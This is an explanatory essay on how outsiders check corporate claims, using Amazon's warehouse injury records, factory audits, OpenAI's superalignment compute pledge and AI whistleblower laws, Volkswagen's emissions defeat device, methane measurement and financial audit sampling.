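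This interest affects which results the coalition emphasises more than it affects the arithmetic. The coalition highlights the 396 sites where the injury rate rose in 2024, from a combined 5.7 to 7.1. A neutral analyst would have pointed out that those sites started below Amazon's overall rate of 6.5, as one would expect if many of them had unusually few injuries in 2023 by chance.

The coalition also counted 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Amazon's Prime Day sale in July 2024, about a third more than the week before. It treats such peaks as evidence of dangerous pressure. But Amazon also has more people working longer hours during a sale, and the filings give hours only for the whole year, so the public data can't show whether each hour of work was riskier that week.

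### Injuries that never reach the form

A 2021 Washington Post analysis found that Amazon's warehouse workers suffered serious injuries at nearly twice the industry's rate. Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims* notes that the news organisation Reveal had reported similar results in 2019. But the Post and the coalition both reanalysed Amazon's own filings, so they could test how Amazon presents its records but not how it keeps them.

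If Amazon consistently records only 70% of the injuries it should, its true injury rate is much higher than its reported one, but the reported percentage improvement over time is still right. If the share recorded falls from 90% to 80%, the reported rate falls by 11% with no change in safety. A target based on recordable injuries gives managers a reason to let recording slip.

Poor recording at other warehouses would distort the comparison in the other direction. If they recorded only half of their serious injuries and Amazon recorded all of its own, the gap between 5.9 and 3.0 would almost disappear. Underreporting on that scale is plausible. Texas Public Radio's *Workplace amputations are on the rise* (2026) cites a 2018 audit by the Labor Department's inspector general, who estimated that half of all severe accidents go unreported. The estimate covers separate reports that employers must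 make about amputations, hospital stays and lost eyes, but it shows how often employers ignore a legal duty to report.

### What the Senate committee obtained

The majority on the Senate's health and labour committee, led by Bernie Sanders, spent 18 months investigating Amazon and published its final report in December 2024. The investigation used public filings, internal Amazon documents and more than 130 interviews with workers. Sanders supports efforts to unionise Amazon, so the committee's leadership shared the coalition's sympathies. The report's finding that Amazon workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as other warehouse workers adds little to the coalition's work, but the internal documents were new evidence because Amazon had written them for its own use.

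The documents supplied the hours missing from the public data. Amazon's internal reports gave injury rates by week, and the rates for Prime Day and the holiday season were by far the highest. So the extra injuries did not come only from extra hours, at least in 2019 and 2020, the years covered by the documents in the July 2024 interim report. The documents also showed that Amazon had filled only 71% of its hiring needs for Prime Day in 2021.

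The committee also learned what Amazon knew about the causes, which no injury log could have shown. After injuries fell in 2020, the company commissioned studies to find out why. One, Project Soteria, found a link between the speed of work and injuries. Another, Project Elderwand, estimated how many repetitive motions a worker could make before the risk became substantial, and found that the existing pace exceeded that limit. Both recommended slowing the work, but executives declined.

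The evidence on record-keeping is more ambiguous. The headlines of Michigan Public's *Amazon manipulated injury data to make warehouses appear safer* (2024) and Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024) suggest that Amazon falsified records. According to the coalition's summary of the report, the committee accused Amazon of publishing misleading comparisons and, separately, of failing to record some injuries properly. The arguments over benchmarks concern the misleading comparisons.

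For the second, the committee relied partly on an internal count of all injuries, which was far higher than the recordable rate. Some gap is normal, because first-aid cases aren't recordable. The interim report gave a figure of 45 injuries per 100 for Prime Day 2019, presumably scaled up from a week to a year. According to the Associated Press, the figure included bruises and superficial cuts that Amazon didn't legally have to report, as well as concussions and other serious injuries that it should have reported.

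The alleged refusal to send hurt workers to outside doctors matters because whether an injury must be recorded depends on its treatment. If a worker with a sprained back gets only an ice pack at the warehouse's own clinic, the injury may never become recordable. Amazon's forms could then be accurate under the rule and still leave out people who needed a doctor. To measure how often this happens, an investigator would need independent doctors to review a random sample of cases from the internal injury list, because the size of the gap alone doesn't show how many injuries Amazon wrongly left out.

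### Amazon's rebuttal and the settlement

Amazon called the interim report "wrong on the facts" and accused the committee of relying on outdated data and unverified anecdotes. It pointed to a 28% fall in its American recordable rate between 2019 and 2023. After the final report, a spokeswoman said the committee had used "out-of-date documents", since the internal studies dated from 2020 and 2021. Amazon described the investigation as an attempt to "twist" information "to support a false narrative" in a statement quoted in Black Enterprise's *Amazon Warehouse Worker Fired While Recovering From On-The-Job Injuries, Lawsuit Says*.

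Amazon says it reports every injury it is required to, apart from an occasional clerical error. Its best evidence is OSHA's six-month inquiry into its records, which counts for more than a reanalysis of the filings because OSHA can demand the underlying documents. But an inquiry that finds no "systemic" errors may still have found individual ones, and if a clinic never referred an injured worker to a doctor, leaving that injury out of the records may not look like an error.

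The legal record since then mostly favours Amazon. In December 2024 OSHA settled a case from an investigation it had opened in 2022. By Amazon's account, OSHA withdrew nine of ten citations over ergonomic hazards such as heavy or repetitive lifting. Amazon accepted the tenth, over how televisions were handled at an Illinois site, and agreed to better enforce its existing policies there. The settlement acknowledged that Amazon's injury rates had improved and required no new safety controls. A few months earlier, a judge in Washington State had dismissed similar claims by the state's regulator.

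OSHA also dropped a citation that bears directly on the missing injuries. The agency had alleged that wellness centre staff at a site near Albany, New York, did not properly refer workers for outside care. Amazon says the citation lacked merit and that its policy lets employees seek outside care whenever they want it. The committee's supporters lose an official finding they might have cited, but the withdrawal doesn't establish what happened at the clinic, since agencies also drop charges that they could not prove or did not want to litigate. Most of the other citations concerned hazards, and a warehouse can have lawful working conditions and still keep incomplete injury records.

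New York State has tried to create records of what the OSHA forms leave out. Its laws require warehouses to give workers their productivity quotas in writing and to evaluate ergonomic risks at each site. Workers at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse asked in June 2026 for the company's written evaluation of its on-site medical programme, and later complained that they had not received it. In November the state's labour department told the groups behind the complaints that it had opened an investigation (Irizarry Aponte, *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*). Amazon says that it complies with the law and doesn't use fixed quotas.

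## What workers and insiders can report

Workers know about injuries that never reached Amazon's filings, so the Senate committee could learn about them through interviews. They also know whether the fire exits are locked on an ordinary day, whether the time cards match the hours, and what managers told them to tell inspectors. Staff at an AI company may know which teams got chips and which safety tests nobody ran.

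Each worker or insider sees only part of the company. A packer can describe her own injury and perhaps a few others on her shift, but she can't tell whether the injury rate across a thousand sites fell by 43%. One credible witness can refute a claim that something never happens, for example that a factory never locks its exits. Checking a claim about a total or an average takes many witnesses, or one who has seen the totals.

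### How monitors collect and test testimony

If an auditor interviews workers at the factory, managers can see whom the auditor picked and how long each interview lasted. Monitors who want franker answers meet workers away from the site, at home or through a union or community group. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, says in *The illusion of assurance* that audits go wrong partly because of advance notice, superficial checklists, lack of time and too little contact with the people affected. Advance notice gives managers time to unlock the exits and coach workers on their answers.

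Coached workers can repeat that they never work on Sundays, but they will struggle to agree on details nobody rehearsed, such as what time the bus left last Thursday. Interviewers therefore question workers separately, ask for specific details, and compare the answers with documents. If ten workers describe unpaid Sunday shifts, delivery logs and electricity bills can show whether the factory was running on those days.

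This takes skill, and the auditing field has not agreed on how to certify it. The labour-rights group Verité and a partner organisation tried to write standards for factory auditors with US State Department backing. Verité's *Promoting Effective Labor Monitoring Standards* (2010) describes a survey with respondents from 43 countries. They agreed that ethics mattered most, but agreed much less on what experience or credentials an auditor needs. Some monitoring groups saw the project as a threat to their business.

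The number of interviews matters as well. Suppose a factory underpays 25 of its 500 workers. An auditor who interviews 20 people at random has about a 35% chance of meeting none of the 25. If only five of the 25 would dare to talk, the chance of hearing nothing rises to 81%. Interviewing 250 people lowers that chance to 3%, but a larger sample doesn't help if nobody dares to talk.

Survey researchers can partly address workers' fear of reporting a problem by adding chance to their answers. Each worker secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, because about half of the workers would say it anyway. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from workers who tossed heads and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of workers have the problem. The method gives a rate but no names, dates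 or documents, and it only works if workers trust that the coin toss protects them.

A complaint line collects evidence between audits, but the number of calls is hard to interpret because fear keeps some workers from calling. Complaints often rise when workers start to trust the line, so a monitor who treats every increase as a sign of worse conditions will penalise sites where workers trust the line.

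People with a grievance are more likely to come forward. A worker who has just been dismissed may exaggerate, but also has less to lose by talking. It makes more sense to check what such people say against records than to discount all of it.

### Two factory disasters

In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. Weeks earlier, an Italian certification firm had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, so the auditors could not have predicted the fire. But it would have killed far fewer people if the exits had been usable, and the people who worked there every day knew the exits were locked.

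The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building, but their job was to check labour conditions, not structural safety. When cracks appeared the day before the collapse, a bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, but garment managers ordered theirs back in.

Better interviews might have revealed the unsafe exits in Karachi. At Rana Plaza, workers could see the cracks but could not calculate how much weight the columns could hold, and even when they were afraid to go in, they had no power to refuse. They needed an engineer and a right, respected by their managers, to refuse unsafe work.

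### Giving workers a formal part

The Bangladesh Accord, which clothing brands and two global union federations signed in the weeks after the Rana Plaza building collapse, sent engineers into factories and published their reports. It also allowed workers to complain about safety and refuse dangerous work. Unions had as many seats as brands on the governing committee and could take a brand to binding arbitration, which they did twice.

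The Accord reported that its engineers found more than 80,000 hazards in the first 1,106 factories, over 70 per factory. By 2018, it reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections. Commercial auditors had been visiting this industry for years, so the number of hazards found is strong evidence that they had missed many or had never had to look for them.

It is less clear how much the unions contributed to the improvement. Most factories missed their original repair deadlines. North American brands set up a parallel scheme without unions as signatories, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which reported a repair rate above 90% when it closed in 2018. Each scheme counted its own repairs and they covered different factories, so the two percentages can't be used to rank them. The Alliance's figure does suggest that specialist engineers and the threat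 of lost orders can get many repairs done without union signatures. The case for the unions' role rests more on enforcement, because a brand that had signed the Accord could not drop its obligations when they became expensive.

The Fair Food Program gives workers a larger part in the monitoring. It grew out of organising by the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' group in Florida, and began with tomato farms. Its monitors aim to interview at least half of the workers on a farm, and they answer a complaint line at all hours. Participating buyers must stop buying from any farm the programme suspends, so a grower can lose customers over a complaint. This works only where enough buyers have joined, and most American farmworkers are on farms outside the programme.

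### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, the post promised the same compute "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". Only insiders could see whether the company provided the compute.

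So the post could mean that the compute would go to the new Superalignment team or to everyone working on the same problem. The amount is even less certain. If OpenAI could use 100 units of compute a year in July 2023, and this doubled every year, it would have a total of 1,500 units over four years.

| Reading of the promise | Units over four years | Share of all compute in those years |
|---|---|---|
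| A fifth of one year's 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity in every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of everything, as capacity grows | 300 | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the reading in the last row, although many people took the promise that way. The team itself didn't know which reading applied. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

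Shortly after OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with its work. They told him that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets. The sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

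Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had already written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, later told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

These witnesses are not independent. They had all seen the same team and were probably all disappointed about it. But five of Kahn's sources said that access to chips got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while one said that the problems dated from the start. This difference suggests that they had not agreed on a story in advance. They also had something to lose, since they told Kahn that they feared for their jobs, their equity or both.

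Their evidence is good on what the team received, but it can't settle whether OpenAI broke the promise. The promise covered four years, and the team lasted about ten months. If OpenAI had spread the compute evenly, the team would have been due about 4% of the July 2023 total by then, so "never close to 20%" is consistent with OpenAI being on schedule. The refused requests are stronger evidence against OpenAI, because a company on schedule would have less reason to turn down the team it had called its "chief basic research bet". Team members also could not see how much compute other teams spent on the same problem.

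### How the promise changed

In a letter in the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research or, if it wasn't dedicating 20%, what the percentage was. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team. It didn't say how much compute it had used. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman described the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

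The 2023 post partly supports him, because in it OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse. The later wording lets OpenAI count those efforts too. Altman's post also leaves out "secured to date", which makes the amount sound larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported it as a pledge of at least 20% "of its computing resources".

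Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly established whether it has kept the promise. The four years run until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI can still keep it. To check, an outsider would need the July 2023 contracts to establish the total, logs of the chip-hours each project used, and a rule for which projects count. That rule could decide the result, because a chip-hour spent making ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests counts under the 2024 wording but not under the 2023 wording.

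### The price of speaking

Before mid-2024, OpenAI's separation agreements included a threat to take back departing employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company removed it. Senator Grassley wrote to OpenAI that its agreements might also be stopping employees from making legally protected reports to regulators.

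A clause can silence people even if no one enforces it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. People who could not afford that risk would have kept quiet, so public accounts come disproportionately from those with savings, strong convictions or other job offers. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, also stress that employees can rarely prove a dismissal was retaliation.

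### What California protects

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway.

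SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Sayidali and colleagues describe the act as protecting safety disclosures only above this threshold, but its second ground for protection has no such limit. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the act, whether or not SB 53's own protections cover them.

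The second ground matters most for company claims, because the act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. An employee who reasonably believed that OpenAI was now misstating its safety compute could argue that it was breaking this rule. OpenAI could answer that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the act accepts as a defence, and the vague wording of its original promise would help its case.

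Even a correct report might not inform the public. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general's annual summaries, due from January 2027, will be anonymised. LawAI adds that the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people have access to the channel.

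### Who is left out

An earlier version of the bill covered contractors. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal among the late changes, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the amendments for narrowing who qualifies. AI companies often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find a problem.

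The act also doesn't protect outside evaluation firms from retaliation, and it doesn't expressly protect an employee who goes to the press. Its list of recipients also omits private assessors. That gap matters in practice. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. An employee who thinks an assessor was given a misleading account is protected for reporting it to the attorney general, if the matter meets the act's conditions, but has no clear protection for correcting the assessor directly.

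The European Union accepts reports from a wider group. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, which should include many contractors. People who use it can stay anonymous while they send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An investigator can therefore test their account by asking for details, as a factory monitor would in an interview. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models.

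According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's general ban on retaliation would not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Before then, people who used the tool relied mainly on its confidentiality. Reports must concern the AI Act or related harmful practices, so a broken promise about compute would qualify only if it also breached a legal duty.

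In the United States, an insider's protection depends heavily on the state. New York's existing law protects contractors as well as employees, even if the danger they report breaks no law. The state's attorney general has opened a confidential portal and invited AI workers to use it, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. A federal bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report AI dangers. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November.

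## Measurements taken outside the company's control

A monitor who can measure a company's effect on the outside world doesn't need an insider to come forward. Outsiders studying Amazon's injury rates had to rely on forms that Amazon filled in, but a monitor measuring car exhaust or a gas leak can choose the instrument, and often the place and time, so gaps in the company's records don't affect the reading. Satellite and thermal images of data centres share this advantage, as do the dust samples that nuclear inspectors collect. However, a reading seldom shows what caused the effect, and it covers only the time when someone was measuring.

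### The test behind Volkswagen's claim

Volkswagen advertised the diesel cars it sold in the United States as clean and certified that they met the federal limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form smog and irritate the lungs. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or 0.043 grams per kilometre.

The official test takes place on rollers in a laboratory. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 31 minutes, covering 17.8 km and never exceeding 91 km/h, while the laboratory measures the exhaust. The fixed pattern makes cars comparable, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what the test will look like. American rules required no road test for cars, and even the follow-up tests on cars that had been driven 50,000 miles took place on rollers.

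European Commission researchers had already found that diesel vehicles in Europe emitted four to seven times their NOx limits on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesels sold under the stricter American limit. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university's team, put the award for this small project at about $69,000, compared with a proposed budget of about $194,000.

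### Three cars on Californian roads

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars in 2013. They rented two and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare a car for them. They checked each car for fault codes and found none. A portable analyser then measured the exhaust while they drove:

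NOx per kilometre = sum of (NOx concentration × exhaust flow × time) ÷ distance

The report doesn't name the cars' makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst performers as Volkswagens. They had the same engine but different NOx controls. One car stored the NOx in a trap that the engine cleaned periodically, and the other broke it down by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust. The third car also used urea. The table gives each car's average NOx emissions as a multiple of the legal limit.

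| Route | Volkswagen with trap | Volkswagen with urea | Third car, with urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Rural and mountain roads | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, also tested both Volkswagens in its certification laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, well under the limit. A car with broken emission controls should have failed there too.

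The contrast is especially clear on the Los Angeles city route because it follows nearly the same streets that regulators used to design the laboratory test. There, the two Volkswagens emitted about 45 and 50 times as much NOx as they had in the laboratory.

Engine temperature, added weight and analyser error explain little of the high NOx results. The road tests began with a warm engine, which should have lowered NOx emissions, since the urea system hardly works until it heats up. The analyser, its gas bottles and two people made the cars about a tenth heavier than in the official test. But on the highway route the Volkswagen with the trap emitted about a quarter less carbon dioxide than its official rating, so its engine was evidently not straining, and it still emitted 14 times the NOx limit. The analyser was not reading too high either. When Thompson and colleagues ran it alongside CARB's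 laboratory instruments, it read 0.015 grams per kilometre and the laboratory instruments read 0.018.

The third car shows that a diesel could come close to the limit in ordinary driving, though it too emitted almost ten times the limit in the mountains, so a high reading on a steep road is weak evidence of cheating. The team also drove the urea-equipped Volkswagen almost 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. It averaged six times the limit but dropped below it on some flat stretches at a steady speed, so its hardware was capable of bringing emissions under the limit.

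Thompson and colleagues suggested engineering causes for the urea car's results, such as a catalyst that was too small or a decision to inject less urea so that owners would refill the tank less often. They did not accuse anyone, and they confined their conclusions to the three cars.

### From an anomaly to an admission

The university could rent a car and measure its exhaust without anyone's permission, but it couldn't make Volkswagen explain the results. CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could ask for an explanation, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. In December 2014, Volkswagen began a recall to update the cars' software. CARB retested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much pollution on the road.

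The regulators finally got an answer by using their power over future sales. A manufacturer needs a new federal certificate for each model year, and the two agencies made it clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the emissions. In a letter to Volkswagen, CARB (2015) dated the company's admission to 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the university's report.

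Volkswagen admitted to installing a "defeat device", software that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution.

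The admission also extended the evidence from two cars to a range of models. Testing two cars could not have shown this, and few people outside Volkswagen could read the software. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced the case, which covered about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2015.

Repairs and penalties also required legal powers. Federal law forbids a manufacturer to refuse a recall that EPA orders, and the Justice Department sued Volkswagen in January 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service. Thiruvengadam says that the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and CARB "carried the torch". He adds that serendipity "played a major role". The ICCT had asked for particular kinds of emission control and had not set out to catch Volkswagen.

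### Counting equipment or measuring the air

Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas. Unlike a car's exhaust, which leaves through a pipe that one company designed, it escapes from wells, tanks, valves and pipelines belonging to thousands of companies. The United States had more than 800,000 active onshore oil and gas wells in 2019, according to *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*.

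Nobody can keep an instrument at every well, so EPA estimates the national total by counting. As *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions* describes, the agency takes measurements from components such as valves and from activities such as completing a well, then scales them up:

total emissions = sum of (number of items × average emissions per item)

American companies have long used similar averages in their own reports. Even if the counts are accurate, the total can be far too low, because a few sites can emit much more than the rest. If 96 sites each leak 1 kg an hour and four faulty ones each leak 25 kg, the total is 196 kg an hour. Applying the normal sites' average to all 100 sites gives 100 kg, about half the true figure. A team that visits only a few sites can easily miss all the faulty ones, just as an auditor who interviews only a few workers can miss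 everyone who is underpaid.

*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) combined measurements that field teams had made just downwind of whole sites. These include everything that escapes from a site, even from equipment nobody thought to inspect. Scaled up to the whole country, they gave an estimate of 13 million tonnes of methane for 2015, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.4 to 15.1 million. EPA's inventory gave 8.1 million, with an interval of 6.7 to 10.2 million. The intervals don't overlap, so ordinary statistical uncertainty is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of the gap came from production sites, where the new estimate was 7.6 million tonnes and EPA's was 3.5 million.

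The team then compared its results with measurements from the air over nine production areas, which together supplied about a third of American gas. An aircraft can measure how much more methane there is downwind of a gas field than upwind. Roughly,

emissions = extra methane per cubic metre × wind speed × width of the plume × height of the plume

An extra 50 micrograms per cubic metre, in a plume 50 km wide and 1 km high with a wind of 5 metres per second, implies emissions of about 45 tonnes an hour. If the wind estimate is 20% too high, the emissions estimate is too. Ground teams measuring near individual sites are prone to different errors, such as choosing unrepresentative sites, so agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two flights. Over the nine areas, the flight and ground totals differed by 11%, with a confidence interval from −17% to 41%. The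 totals are compatible, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a substantial error in either.

Alvarez and several co-authors worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for methane cuts, while others came from universities and federal agencies. "Closing the methane gap" reports that large field studies generally find emissions about 1.5 times the inventory's figure. EPA later lowered its estimate for 2015, which widened the gap with Alvarez and colleagues' estimate from 60% to 70%.

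Faulty equipment is the most likely explanation for the high readings. In *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017) added up the expected emissions from every component on production sites in the Barnett Shale, a gas region in Texas. The total was two-thirds of what independent site measurements had found. Some routine operations also release a lot of gas, but they would have to happen more than ten times as often to explain the high readings.

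### Whose emissions, and per unit of what

The national gap doesn't show that any particular company misreported. An aircraft circling a gas field measures methane from every operator below, and from cattle and landfills. Scientists can subtract much of the farm and landfill methane by measuring ethane, which natural gas usually contains and those sources don't emit. But measuring ethane doesn't distinguish one gas company's emissions from another's. To do that, someone has to measure close enough to tell the sites apart, check the wind, and find out who was operating the site that day.

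A company can also look better or worse depending on what its emissions are divided by. Johnson, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Methane by the Numbers*, examined six common measures of methane intensity and found that half assign all the methane to gas production, even where a well also yields oil. Suppose two fields each leak 10 tonnes of methane. One produces 1,000 tonnes of gas, and the other produces 100 tonnes of gas and a great deal of oil. Their loss rates are 1% and 10%, although the second field may leak no more per unit of energy. As a field's gas production approaches zero, the rate approaches infinity. The often-quoted figure from Alvarez and colleagues, that emissions equalled 2.3% of American gas production, also divides methane from oil and gas operations by gas alone, which makes it a poor standard for judging an oil company, though it is a reasonable national statistic.

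### An hour of measurement, a year of claims

A brief aerial survey can be good evidence about an industry's emissions but nearly useless for checking one small operator. Companies usually report emissions for a year, while a plane may spend a few minutes over a site. If 1,000 sites each leak heavily 5% of the time, at random, one flight over all of them finds about 50 leaks and gives a fair estimate of the total. A second flight a month later also finds about 50, mostly at different sites. A company with ten of these sites has a 60% chance of showing no leaks on a single flight and a 0.2% chance of showing none on twelve monthly flights.

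Aircraft usually fly in daylight, when workers are also more likely to be doing jobs that release gas. Alvarez and colleagues considered whether this had inflated the aerial estimates and thought it unlikely. Results in the car tests also varied with conditions. The Volkswagen with the trap emitted 0.41 grams of NOx per kilometre on one highway run and 0.81 on another, when it met rush-hour traffic and its soot filter was cleaning itself. Both results were far above the limit, so the variation didn't affect the verdict, though it would have mattered for a car close to the limit.

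Several years of data can show that progress on one measure of methane is not progress on another. *Declining methane emissions and steady, high leakage rates observed over multiple years* tracked one western American basin in which emissions fell but the share of gas that leaked did not. An operator there could truthfully report lower emissions without having become better at preventing leaks. *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities* used satellite and surface observations and found the reverse nationally. The industry's leak rate fell steadily over that period, while its total emissions surged after 2017 because production grew. The study also found larger swings from year to year than official reports showed.

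Instruments also miss small sources. Alvarez and colleagues describe a survey in which aircraft with infrared cameras checked about 8,000 production sites and found large plumes at roughly 4% of them. The cameras could detect only leaks above about 3 to 10 kg an hour, two to seven times what an average site emits. The survey never detected pneumatic controllers or equipment leaks, the two largest sources in EPA's inventory. The lack of a visible plume at the other sites therefore doesn't show that they had no emissions. The cameras would miss a hundred sites leaking 2 kg an hour each, even though together they would release 200 kg an hour.

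How accurate an instrument must be depends on the size of the discrepancy. An analyser that reads 20% too high can't make a legal car look 14 times over the limit, but it would account for a good part of a 60% gap. Critics have suggested that a widely used methane instrument malfunctions and gives low readings. Alvarez and colleagues concluded that this could not explain why measured emissions from production were more than double the official figure.

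### When the company recognises the test

Volkswagen deliberately programmed its software to cheat automatically, but people also behave differently when they know someone is measuring. Researchers need an operator's cooperation to measure methane on its site. Operators with low emissions are probably more willing to agree, and workers may fix a leak before the team arrives. Alvarez and colleagues say this bias is very hard to estimate, so they relied mainly on downwind measurements made with little or no warning to the operator.

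After the Volkswagen case, regulators made their car tests less predictable. EPA announced in September 2015 that it would screen for defeat devices, and CARB told manufacturers to expect enhanced testing of diesels. CARB then used new screening tests, alongside the standard ones, on Volkswagen and Audi diesels with 3-litre engines. According to CARB's *Air Resources Board orders Volkswagen, Audi & Porsche to draft recall plan*, Audi officials admitted that these cars contained three undisclosed devices affecting emissions. CARB gave the companies 45 business days to draft a recall plan.

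Results from unpredictable tests are harder to compare. The third car in the West Virginia study drove the Los Angeles city route on a public holiday, averaging 38 km/h, while the Volkswagens averaged 24 km/h in weekday traffic. Traffic may explain part of the difference between their results. A fixed laboratory test avoids this problem, so regulators have reason to keep it for ranking cars and to use varied road tests to check whether the ranking holds elsewhere. Road tests can become recognisable too, if every inspector drives the same route or attaches the same bulky equipment to the exhaust pipe.

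## How auditors confirm claims, are paid and are rechecked

Researchers could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but to check how much money a company has in the bank, someone has to go through its books and ask the bank. Auditors have established methods for this, which also work on claims about injuries or emissions. The methods fail when the auditor accepts evidence that management could have altered, or when the auditor has a reason not to find problems.

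### An audit, step by step

Suppose a company reports that customers owe it €100 million. The auditor first breaks this figure into assertions, which are separate statements that could each be wrong: the customers exist, they owe the money, the amounts are right, the debts belong to this year, and no debts are missing. The auditor also decides how large an error must be to matter to a reader of the accounts, in this example €5 million.

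Checking every invoice would cost too much, so the auditor draws a sample. One common method gives every euro the same chance of selection, so large invoices are more likely to be picked than small ones. If €5 million of the €100 million in debts were invented, each draw would have a 5% chance of picking an invented euro, and the chance that all 60 draws missed would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 60 draws can therefore be about 95% confident that invented debts total less than €5 million.

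The auditor then traces each selected entry to the order, delivery note and payment behind it. This can expose a sale that never happened, but not one that the company left out of its books. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from the documents and look for the matching entries. For example, to find injuries missing from a warehouse's injury log, the auditor would start from clinic invoices or insurance claims.

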